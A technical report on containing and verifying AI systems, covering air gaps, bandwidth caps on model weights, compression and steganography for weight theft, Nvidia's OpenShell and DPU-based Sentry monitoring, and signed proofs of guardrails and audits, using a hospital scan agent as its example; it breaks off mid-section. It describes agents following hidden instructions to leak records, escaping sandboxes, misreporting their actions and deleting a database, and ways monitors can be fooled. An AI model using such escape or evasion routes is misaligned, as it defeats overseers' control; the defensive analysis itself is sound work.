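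Most of the practical danger to air-gapped networks comes from what people carry in. RAND also cites Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2021) of the security company ESET, who examined 17 sets of malicious tools for attacking such networks and found that all 17 relied on USB drives.

### Keeping others out and keeping an AI system in

The hospitals also have to consider that their own agent might follow hidden instructions in a referral letter and try to send patient records to a stranger.

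A TEE is the wrong tool for stopping an agent from leaking data, because it is designed to keep others out. It does not control what the program inside sends over the network, so an agent in a flawless TEE can still leak every record it can read.

In an ordinary virtual machine, by contrast, the host is trusted and the program inside is not. The hypervisor decides which devices and connections the program can use, and can search its memory for signs of trouble. If the hospitals move the agent to a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can still cut off its network connection but can no longer search the agent's memory.

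Nvidia's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design* includes in its threat model an attacker who has taken over the operating system inside the agent's virtual machine. Any rule that depends on that operating system then fails, so the limits have to be enforced from outside the virtual machine, for example by the hypervisor or a DPU, a separate processor on the server's network path.

A TEE can help contain an AI system if the program it runs is restrictive enough. At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND calls for the TEE to run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response. The containment depends on this code, which is hard to write. RAND points out that someone could extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips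 have no mechanism to stop attacks like this, which combine permitted operations to steal the model.

They also count a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a type of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines. They expect defences against spies to cover much of this threat, and their draft contains no measures specific to it. That expectation seems right for limits on outgoing data, which work the same way whether a person or a model is sending it. Background checks and locked doors help less, because the model is already inside for legitimate reasons.

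### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Large AI models have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. The time needed to copy one out is

time = size in bits / bits per second

A cap on outgoing traffic helps even if a thief has defeated every other protection. Sending out one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. At 10 megabits a second it takes a little over nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

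Anthropic introduced such caps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as "preliminary" and gives no rate. The company says its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It hopes eventually to set limits so low that a thief who has deeply compromised its systems would still struggle to finish the theft unnoticed. It says setting the limits also helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

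RAND's five security levels describe what an AI company would need to protect model weights from increasingly capable thieves. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Where the weights are | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in an ordinary cloud, with access controls | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Only on servers, never on laptops | None listed |
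| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | On machines that run nothing less secure | Under 1% of the weights a year, as one option for researchers' access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-level attackers | In a physically separate setup | About 5% of the weights a year over all connections, enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them | In a fully isolated network or a special tamper-proof device | 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network |

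The limits differ in scope as well as size. The 1% limit at SL3 applies only where researchers run code of their choice on the weights, whereas the 5% limit at SL4 covers every connection, including answers to customers. Protection at SL5 comes more from reviewers than from the limit of 50 gigabytes a month, which would be enough to remove a one-terabyte model in 20 months. Several people must approve each removal, and RAND expects removals to be rare.

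RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. How much a limit would disrupt legitimate work depends largely on what the machines are for. For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 limit of 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 12,700 bits a second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a person who uses a model only for text receives 240,000 bits a day. The limit would therefore allow the model to serve about 4,600 such people, and perhaps a few times more if the company compressed the text. That might be enough for a research laboratory, but not for a company running a popular chatbot.

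Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose models do AI research internally, where most of the value never has to leave. They put the machines that hold the weights in "weight enclaves", use hardware to cap how much data can flow out, and suggest ways to reduce how much needs to, such as deleting the model's reasoning and sending out only its conclusions.

A cap protects only things that are much larger than the normal output. If the hospitals' fracture model takes up two gigabytes, it could be copied out in 27 minutes at 10 megabits a second, while a patient's record would take an instant. Research ideas are smaller still. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. The cap also doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. According to a speaker in the undated talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI,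 developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

### Compression, patience and hidden messages

A thief can shrink the weights before stealing them. Companies already run models at four bits per weight instead of 16, and RAND advises defenders to assume that thieves will do the same. It adds that part of a model may be dangerous on its own, and recommends planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

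Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could compress a stolen model. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. The team grouped the weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and retrained the model. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% originally. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

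That is a reduction of about 14 times, and it changes the sum considerably.

| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | After 14-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 16 hours |
| 12,700 bits a second (RAND's 5% a year) | 20 years | 17 months |
| 890 bits a second (400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for SL3) | 285 years | 20 years |

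Whether large models compress this well is uncertain. A seven-billion-weight model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be compressible by 100 times or more. They base this on a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked.

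If the defender inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside normal answers, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief controls the server and collects the answers through fake customer accounts. The theft then takes T days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper's example uses a model of 1.8 trillion weights (28.8 trillion bits), 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of 10%. With text alone, the model takes 6,000 days to extract uncompressed and 188 days if compressed 32 times. If each account also receives one image a day, the uncompressed model takes 118 days and the compressed one takes under four.

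The longer a theft takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is 0.999^T, which is about 0.25% for 6,000 days and 83% for 188. Brown and colleagues chose the 0.1% themselves, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out the greater risk of discovery from heavier activity. The 32-fold compression would also noticeably damage the stolen model. At a similar level of compression, their small model's score dropped to 48.4%.

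If stealing a model takes long enough, the model may also no longer be worth having by the time the theft is complete. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) aims to slow thieves that much by checking the model's answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number determines which one it outputs. If the random numbers come from a known seed, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and predict nearly every token. Rounding differences between runs explain most of the exceptions. A thief who hides data in the answers has to change tokens, and too many unexplained changes raise an alarm.

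On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But compressing the weights 14-fold would cut those 200 days to two weeks. The check also would not catch a model that reveals its weights while running exactly as intended. And it has to run for months without overwhelming the security team with false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) covers statistical tests designed for such continuous monitoring.

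### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation makes ordinary work slower. An air-gapped machine cannot download a security update, so someone has to check the update, copy it to a disk and carry it in. Attestation also becomes less reliable, because a verifier behind an air gap has to use the last list of revoked certificates that someone brought in, and may accept firmware that the maker has since withdrawn.

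Anything brought into an isolated network can be an attack. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a staging area, where software and people check it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a skilled adversary has prepared it.

The SL5 draft would make training across several sites especially difficult, because each weight enclave must sit in a single building and any transfer above the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted disks. Data centres that train one model together normally exchange gradients every few seconds or minutes. The SL5 draft suggests, as a speculative idea, exchanging them once a day by courier. It acknowledges that these requirements may make such training infeasible.

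RAND's local alternative for researchers at SL3 is a room with no outside connections, where they can run any code on the weights as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. This gives them more freedom than a capped connection but is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build data centres that meet it with proven technology, provided they only run finished models. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

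The hospitals could train their fracture model on a disconnected network without much trouble, because the scans go in once and one model comes out. The agent, however, has to consult records and order tests all day, so it would be useless without connections to the hospitals' other systems. Its isolation therefore depends on which requests can pass between it and those systems, and on whether it can tamper with whatever allows or blocks them.

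## Enforcing an agent's limits from a separate processor

The simplest way to check the agent's requests is to run a program on its own server that reads each outgoing request and blocks those that break the rules. But an agent that exploits a bug to gain administrator rights on that server can stop the program, rewrite the rules or feed the program false information.

Many agents run in containers, and containers have had bugs that let programs escape. In 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a critical escape flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*).

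A DPU on the server's network path runs its own operating system in its own memory. An agent that has taken over the server can send any packets, but the DPU still controls which of them go further. Nvidia says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the rules its BlueField DPUs enforce. That is true only if the server's administrators cannot reconfigure the DPU from the server, the server has no second network card or other route out, and the DPU's software has no bug that a malicious packet could exploit. To meet the first condition, an Nvidia deployment guide, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), uses a restricted "Zero-Trust mode".

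### OpenShell and Sentry

Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. In its launch post, Nvidia (2026) refers to reports from several AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments, and says some of the agents misreported what they had done. The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is software that confines an agent to a sandbox (a restricted environment) and checks its requests against a policy. Sentry is a design for using a BlueField-4 DPU to monitor the agent and, if necessary, stop it.

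| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenShell | Released. Version 0.1.0 is open source and runs on Intel-type and Arm processors |
| Sentry | Optional reference design that requires supported Nvidia hardware |
| Argus, which reads the server's memory for Sentry | Already deployable on the older BlueField-3 in January 2026 |
| Quarantine within milliseconds | Nvidia's claim |
| Up to 20% more agents per system with Sentry on BlueField-4 | Nvidia's claim, about capacity and not safety |

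In October, Nvidia incorporated both parts into the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a larger design that other companies can build from. Rubin GPUs run the models, Vera CPUs run the agents and BlueField-4 DPUs run Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that Nvidia calls this architecture "available now", which does not mean that many customers are using it. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) describes security companies as "integrating" support and banks as working with Nvidia to "explore" the design. Anthropic is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with its Claude Managed Agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026).

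### One request, step by step

Suppose Dr Osei's agent has read scan 88213 and now has to decide whether to order another. If the hospitals used both parts of Nvidia's platform, the request would go as follows.

1. The agent describes the scan to its model and asks what to do. In Nvidia's design, the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can inspect both the question and the answer. The model recommends a second scan.
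2. The agent writes an order to the records system. Rules in the kernel of the server's operating system limit which files it can open and which programs it can start. It can reach the network only through a supervisor, a separate program paired with its sandbox.
3. The supervisor checks the policy. Nvidia explains that OpenShell blocks every connection by default, and allows one only if the destination and the program making the request match the same entry. A policy can also allow reading from a service but not writing to it.
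4. If the policy permits the order, a proxy attaches the credential. The agent never holds the credential, so hidden instructions cannot make the agent reveal it. For a credential tied to a private key, the proxy would have to control that key too.
5. The order reaches the DPU. There, a gateway called DOCA Tower decrypts it and applies a second set of rules. Argus can add information about the sender, such as whether its container matches a hash the hospitals have approved.
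6. Sentry forwards the order, refuses it or quarantines the agent by cutting off its communications.

If the supervisor refuses the order in step 3, the agent can ask for more access. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* says OpenShell uses a formal logic-based prover to check the permissions a policy would grant. A prover examines everything the policy would allow, including requests nobody has thought to test. It might find that a rule written to let the agent order scans would also let it delete them.

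A person can make the final decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes an integration with the messaging service Slack that lets users approve or reject requests for extra permissions. *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes Nvidia's earlier, stricter design for agent workspaces, which requires human approval for every action that changes something in another system. Under that rule, Dr Osei would have to approve every scan. She would catch some needless ones, but she might stop reading the requests carefully if she received fifty a day.

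The DPU is most useful when OpenShell has failed and the agent tries something that a simple rule forbids. The table gives invented cases and assumes the hospitals have put the same rules on both processors.

| What the agent attempts | OpenShell, while it works | Sentry, if the agent has taken over the server |
|---|---|---|
| Send a patient's record to an unknown address | Blocks it | Blocks it |
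| Start an unapproved program | Blocks it | May detect it from the server's memory |
| Read another patient's record | Blocks it if the policy specifies the patient | Blocks it if the policy specifies the patient and the DPU can decrypt the request |
| Order a needless scan within its limit | Allows it | Allows it |
| Hide one patient's details in the notes on another's order | Allows it | Allows it unless a classifier notices |

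### Reading the server's memory and files

Network traffic shows what the agent sends, but not which program sent it or whether somebody altered that program. Argus gets this information through direct memory access, a standard way for devices to read a computer's memory without involving its processor. It identifies the Linux kernel version and uses a map for that version to find the lists of running programs in memory. It then copies those parts of memory and compares the programs' hashes and behaviour with the expected ones.

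Because Argus runs on the DPU, an intruder on the server cannot switch it off. But an intruder who controls the kernel can change the lists that Argus reads, for example by removing a malicious program. Attackers have long used this technique to hide from other security tools. Nvidia calls the server's memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity", but this is true only as long as no intruder controls the kernel.

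Argus also monitors only part of what happens. An older version of Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says it extracts information only from kernel structures, which Nvidia presents as a privacy protection. Argus could therefore report that the agent had opened a connection, but not what the agent intended to send. Argus then supported only Linux on Intel-type processors, and Nvidia had tested it with only one kind of hypervisor. Nvidia now lists Arm processors as supported too.

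An agent can also do damage without sending anything, by deleting or altering files. A DPU function called DOCA Vault can prevent this for files on network storage. The DPU presents the storage to the server as a local drive, so every attempt to open, read or write a file passes through the DPU. Vault uses information from Argus to determine whether the program making the attempt has permission. Vault doesn't protect a drive attached directly to the server, because that drive's data doesn't pass through the DPU.

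### What encryption hides from the DPU

The DPU can check more if it can decrypt the traffic. If it can't, it can still observe the address at each end, the amount of data and the timing. It may also be able to read the name of the destination server, which programs often send unencrypted when they open a connection. An older Nvidia document describes filtering on this name. DOCA Flow, which filters packets in the DPU's network hardware, can also block forbidden connections without decrypting them.

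With this information, the DPU could allow connections to records.hospital.example and block all others. But it could not distinguish a request to read one patient's record from a request to delete it, because both look like encrypted data going to the same server.

DOCA Tower gets around this by acting as the other end of the agent's encrypted connection. It decrypts the request, checks it and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The agent's server has to accept the DPU's certificate in place of the records system's, and programs built to accept only the original certificate will refuse to connect. If the agent separately encrypts part of the message, Tower can't read that part. It could block such messages, but that would also block legitimate encrypted files.

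Decryption also lets whoever manages the DPU read the patients' data, so an operator-run DPU that decrypted every request would undo much of the protection of confidential computing. The hospitals could manage the DPU themselves or require attestation of its software. Otherwise, they would have to limit the DPU to checking addresses and server names, and run the detailed checks inside the confidential virtual machine, where an agent that took over the machine could interfere with those checks.

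Argus also conflicts with confidential computing, because it could not inspect an agent inside a confidential virtual machine unless the machine was configured to share the relevant data. A hospital that wants to hide the agent's memory from the operator therefore has to give up most of this monitoring.

Simple packet filtering runs in hardware, but checking the content of a request usually takes ordinary software, even though Nvidia's phrase "in silicon" suggests that fixed circuits enforce all the rules. Tower uses Envoy, an open-source proxy. When the networking company Tetrate tested Envoy on a BlueField-3, the rules about content ran on the DPU's 16 general-purpose processor cores, even when special circuits handled the encryption. The agent can't directly reach software on a DPU, but that software can still have bugs. A bug in Argus, the monitoring software, could be especially serious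 because Argus needs privileged access that lets it read the whole server's memory.

### Forbidden acts that look like permitted ones

Even with every message decrypted, a rule can only check what its author has specified. The hospitals can write a rule that limits Dr Osei's agent to two further scans, but not one that allows only necessary scans, because deciding what is necessary takes medical judgement. The rule therefore cannot distinguish an order based on a misread fracture from a good one. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) says that the platform mainly limits what an agent can do, and does not by itself stop a model from making mistakes or deceiving people.

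For cases that fixed rules can't decide, Sentry can use AI models to classify the agent's communications and look for drift from its expected behaviour. In its October post on Sentry, Nvidia (2026) says these classifiers can work inline, before a message goes through, or out of band, in parallel with the traffic. An inline classifier can stop a harmful order before it leaves, but it delays every legitimate order. An out-of-band classifier causes no delay, but it may not raise the alarm until after a harmful order has arrived.

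Classifiers also make mistakes. If the hospitals' agents send 10,000 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 50 false alarms a day. If each one led to quarantine, doctors would soon ask for a less sensitive classifier, which would miss more harmful requests. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it is unclear whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, and that much depends on how customers configure the policies.

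### What Nvidia tested

Nvidia has published results from one adversarial experiment on OpenShell. Biometric Update reports that challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer decided whether to approve their proposals for new permissions.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions by the AI reviewer | 416 |
| Proposals with write authority that the reviewer wrongly approved | 1 |
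| Resulting policies that OpenShell rejected before they took effect | 1 |
| Writes to the protected repository | 0 |

The AI reviewer's one mistake, an error rate of about 0.24% of its decisions, shows why it helps to have a second check that does not rely on a language model's judgement. At that rate, if the hospitals' agents made 10,000 similar proposals a year, the reviewer would wrongly approve about 24, and the hospitals would depend on OpenShell to reject all of them.

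Biometric Update describes the wrongly approved proposal as malformed, but does not say whether OpenShell rejected it for its faulty format or for granting write access. If the format was the reason, a well-formed proposal with the same permission might have got through.

Twelve sessions are also too few to establish that breaches are rare. Even if 22% of such sessions ended in a forbidden write, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve. This estimate is rough because it treats the sessions as independent and equally dangerous, which they were not. The agents also pursued only one goal. Success at protecting a code repository from changes is little evidence about whether OpenShell would stop an agent from leaking patient records that it has permission to read.

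The experiment's reported results concern OpenShell and the AI reviewer, not Sentry. There also seems to be no public test of Sentry, by Nvidia or anyone independent, in which an agent takes over a server and the DPU has to contain it. Such a test would be far more informative about the hardware layer, since Sentry is meant for that situation.

### How fast is "milliseconds"?

Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. HotHardware said at the launch that there were few details about what this meant. The October announcement repeated the claim, and Help Net Security attributed it to Nvidia. No published measurement appears to support it.

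A useful measurement would specify when timing starts. The DPU can cut a network connection very quickly, but detecting a problem may take far longer, particularly if Argus has to detect a change in memory or an AI classifier has to process a long exchange. Nvidia also says that its DOCA functions detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the server, but gives neither time. At that ratio, if the slower method took ten minutes, the faster one would take 0.6 seconds.

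A few milliseconds can be too long if the DPU lets data through while checking it. A connection of 100 gigabits a second carries about 62 megabytes in five milliseconds, enough for the written records of hundreds of patients. Refusing a request before forwarding it avoids this problem, so a strict list of permitted destinations protects the hospitals better than a fast quarantine. Quarantine is more useful against damage that takes several steps or several seconds. Tom's Hardware mentions an AI coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Sentry might stop a similar agent in time, but only if its rules or classifiers recognised the deletion as forbidden.

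Withdrawing an agent's permissions is slower. Nvidia says AI Passport, an integration from the software company ServiceNow, lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds.

### Designs from other companies

Marvell, which makes DPUs under the name OCTEON, worked with Red Hat and F5 on a design that checks requests at the other end of the connection, in front of the servers that provide tools and data to agents. Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes how the NGINX Plus proxy runs on a DPU, where it decrypts incoming requests, checks their OAuth tokens and sends each session to the right server. Moving this work to the DPU also frees the tool servers' own processors.

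For the hospitals, Marvell's DPU would protect the records system, whereas Sentry would monitor the server where the agent runs. The proxy could reject any request that lacks a valid token, even from a machine the hospitals don't control. But the functions Marvell lists do not include inspecting the agent's memory or its exchanges with the model. The proxy's token check will not reveal that an agent with a valid token is following hidden instructions.

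Akamai sells network segmentation that runs on Nvidia's BlueField DPUs. It limits which machines can connect to each other, so an agent that takes over one server cannot easily move to another. Segmentation can block only commands that need a forbidden connection. An agent could still delete local files or misuse a service it has permission to reach. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories* therefore overstates the protection when it says that segmentation prevents a compromised agent from executing unauthorised commands.

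Using a second supplier would also address a weakness that Hardwareluxx points out in Nvidia's platform. Nvidia makes both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A separate DPU protects against an agent that has taken over the server, but a mistake in Nvidia's code could affect both the server and the DPU. If the hospitals ran Sentry beside the agent and Marvell's proxy in front of the records system, an attacker would have to get past two companies' products. The hospitals would then have to keep two sets of rules consistent, and a request that satisfied both would still go through.

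## Proving that a guardrail or policy was in force

Rules on a DPU or in a sandbox protect whoever manages them. Suppose the hospitals stop running the scan agent and rent it as an online service from the software company. The company promises to check every answer with a guardrail, which is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. But the company could switch the guardrail off to save time. An attestation report shows which program a machine loaded, but not whether that program checked the answer Dr Osei has just received, so the hospitals need evidence that covers each individual answer.

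### A signed report for each answer

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that provides this evidence while letting the company keep its agent secret. Only the guardrail and the program around it have to be public.

1. The company starts a public wrapper program in a TEE. The wrapper includes the guardrail and its settings, so the TEE's measurement covers them.
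2. The company loads its private agent into the wrapper, which passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. For a question x, the agent and the guardrail produce a response r, and the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r).
4. The TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and d.
5. Dr Osei's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and hashes the question and response to see whether they give d.

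If the company removes the guardrail, the measurement changes. If it edits the response afterwards, d no longer matches.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. A small server inside the enclave was the agent's only route to its language model, GPT-5.1, so the guardrail received everything that passed between them. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches.

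| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds more, and checking one took five. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small server that could otherwise run OpenClaw. The difference in dollars is modest, at about $140 a month instead of $8.

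The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected the tampering every time. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't test what happens when a company leaves the guardrail in place and looks for a way around it.

Even a genuine proof has gaps. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' servers, so the report covers the code that called them but not the models themselves. In the version deployed as a chatbot on Telegram, d covers only the response. A reply of "No, that is not a fracture" could therefore carry a valid proof even if it answered a question about a different scan. The company can also send an answer with no proof, so the hospitals would have to configure the records system to reject any order that arrives without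 one.

### A valid proof of an unsafe answer

Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe cases in the researchers' test, so 46 of every 100 unsafe cases would get past it with a valid proof. It also wrongly flagged 11% of the safe cases. These rates imply that about 23% of all the test cases were unsafe, compared with 13% of those the guardrail let through. The proof assures Dr Osei that her answer went through a filter with these error rates, which is useful, but much less so than a badge saying "guardrail verified" would suggest.

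Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company can run a private copy and reword a harmful answer until it passes. If each rewording had an independent 46% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 84% of the time. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that attaches a valid proof to misleading answers, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

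The unmeasured agent is another weak point because it runs inside the same TEE as the guardrail. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail after the TEE has taken the measurement. The researchers suggest accepting only prompts from the company and no executable code. That would prevent the bypass, but it would exclude agents that depend on the company's private tools.

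### Audits of a secret model with secret questions

A guardrail proof also doesn't show how good the model is. A TEE can certify a model's test score, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to cases where the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. The auditor keeps the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on the answers.

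Both sides check a TEE's attestation and send it their encrypted material. The TEE runs the audit, then signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public register where people can add entries but not remove them. When Dr Osei later sends a scan, a TEE confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs a second statement that links the model, her question, the answer and the audit score. She or a regulator can check this second statement.

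The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on Nitro Enclaves. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. Without a GPU, it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Schnabl and colleagues give prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU server, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches their ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect confidential GPUs to bring the cost ratio down to about five, and the small slowdowns that Nvidia has since reported for inference suggest it could fall further.

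The researchers audited a compressed copy of the model because the enclave had too little memory for the full one. A signed statement can show that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The copy scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the GPU server scored 58.9%, partly because it also had room for longer inputs. A dishonest developer could deploy a full model whose faults disappear in the compressed copy.

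The developer could also run the audit repeatedly and keep the best result. Three runs of the compressed model on different machines gave toxic-output rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. The researchers attribute the variation to randomness in how the model's words are selected. If the developer controls the network connection, it can stop a bad result from reaching the log. But the auditor must resend the questions for each run, so an honest auditor who counts the runs will notice the repeats.

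### Property attestation from training to chat

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed statements to most of a model's life, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, testing and conversations with users. It calls this property attestation. A measured program runs each operation in a confidential virtual machine with an H100 attached. The processor signs the name of the operation, a challenge from whoever requested it, hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the GPU's own report. A customer or regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with values from someone they trust. They can also link statements, for example one showing that model B came from fine-tuning model A on a certain set of scans and another showing that model B gave today's answer.

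Training data is difficult to hash reliably. A large dataset stays on the operator's disk, and the program reads it in random order. If the program hashes the whole dataset before training, the operator can replace a scan after the hash is taken. If it instead hashes each scan as it arrives, combining it with the previous hash as a TPM register does, the result depends on the random order and never matches the expected value.

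The solution is a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records so that their order doesn't affect the result. Suppose three scans have hashes of 12, 45 and 31, and the program divides their product by 97 and keeps the remainder. The remainder is 56 in any order. If the operator replaces the scan that hashes to 45 with one that hashes to 46, the remainder is 40. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime instead of 97. It also hashes each scan together with its position in the dataset, so the result changes if an operator supplies scan 7 when the program requests scan 3.

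The cost depends on how much work the operation involves. In the training and fine-tuning tests below, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without the proof | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| A session of 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| A single question to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

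Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the overhead takes up 66% of the total time for the single question, so Dr Osei would wait about three times as long as without it. Most of the delay comes from hashing the model's 15 gigabytes, so it matters much less over a long session.

The team also used Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to confirm that the protocol's security goals held. This rules out some design errors, but not bugs in the program or weaknesses in the chips. The threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. The team leaves proofs for training spread over many machines to future work.

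A dishonest developer can no longer lie about which data it used, but it can still get a valid proof using poisoned scans or an easy test. The hashes help only if someone independent has examined the datasets they identify.

### Records of what an agent did

When an agent orders a scan, the hospitals may later need to establish who authorised the order and which model made it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from the action evidence package, a signed log of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes this log, so the log is not independent evidence of what that software did. If the company replaced the audited model with a cheaper one, the log would still look in order.

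Sokolov's remedy is to use a TPM to attest to the machine's state at the time of the action. The TPM signs its register values, including a measurement of the model, together with a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce from an independent checker. The checker then uses the log and the policy to decide whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. Separately, it uses the TPM's report to decide whether the machine's state is attested, contested (different from the approved state) or expired (too old to rely on). An action that is authorised but contested deserves the most attention, because it looks proper in the log but came from a machine in the wrong state.

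Sokolov tested four cases. The correct machine came out as attested, a machine with a different model measurement as contested, and a replayed report as expired. In the fourth case, the checker rejected a forged outcome. But the TPM was a software emulator, the log was invented, and an arbitrary value stood in for the model's hash. Every action was authorised, so the trial didn't test the other authorisation verdicts. Sokolov presents the work as a feasibility demonstration on emulated hardware.

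A dishonest deployer can also leave an action out of the log. In an April 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian keeps the chain of records, so the operator can't delete an entry later but could still fail to submit one. The hospitals can catch this by comparing the custodian's records with the orders their own records system received. A common format would make such comparisons easier, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning.

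### TRACE

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is meant to combine such evidence in one portable record. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the confidential computing company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute as its developers. They introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over governance of TRACE.

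The TRACE specification (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. The right-hand column below lists ways a dishonest deployer might still mislead someone with a valid record.

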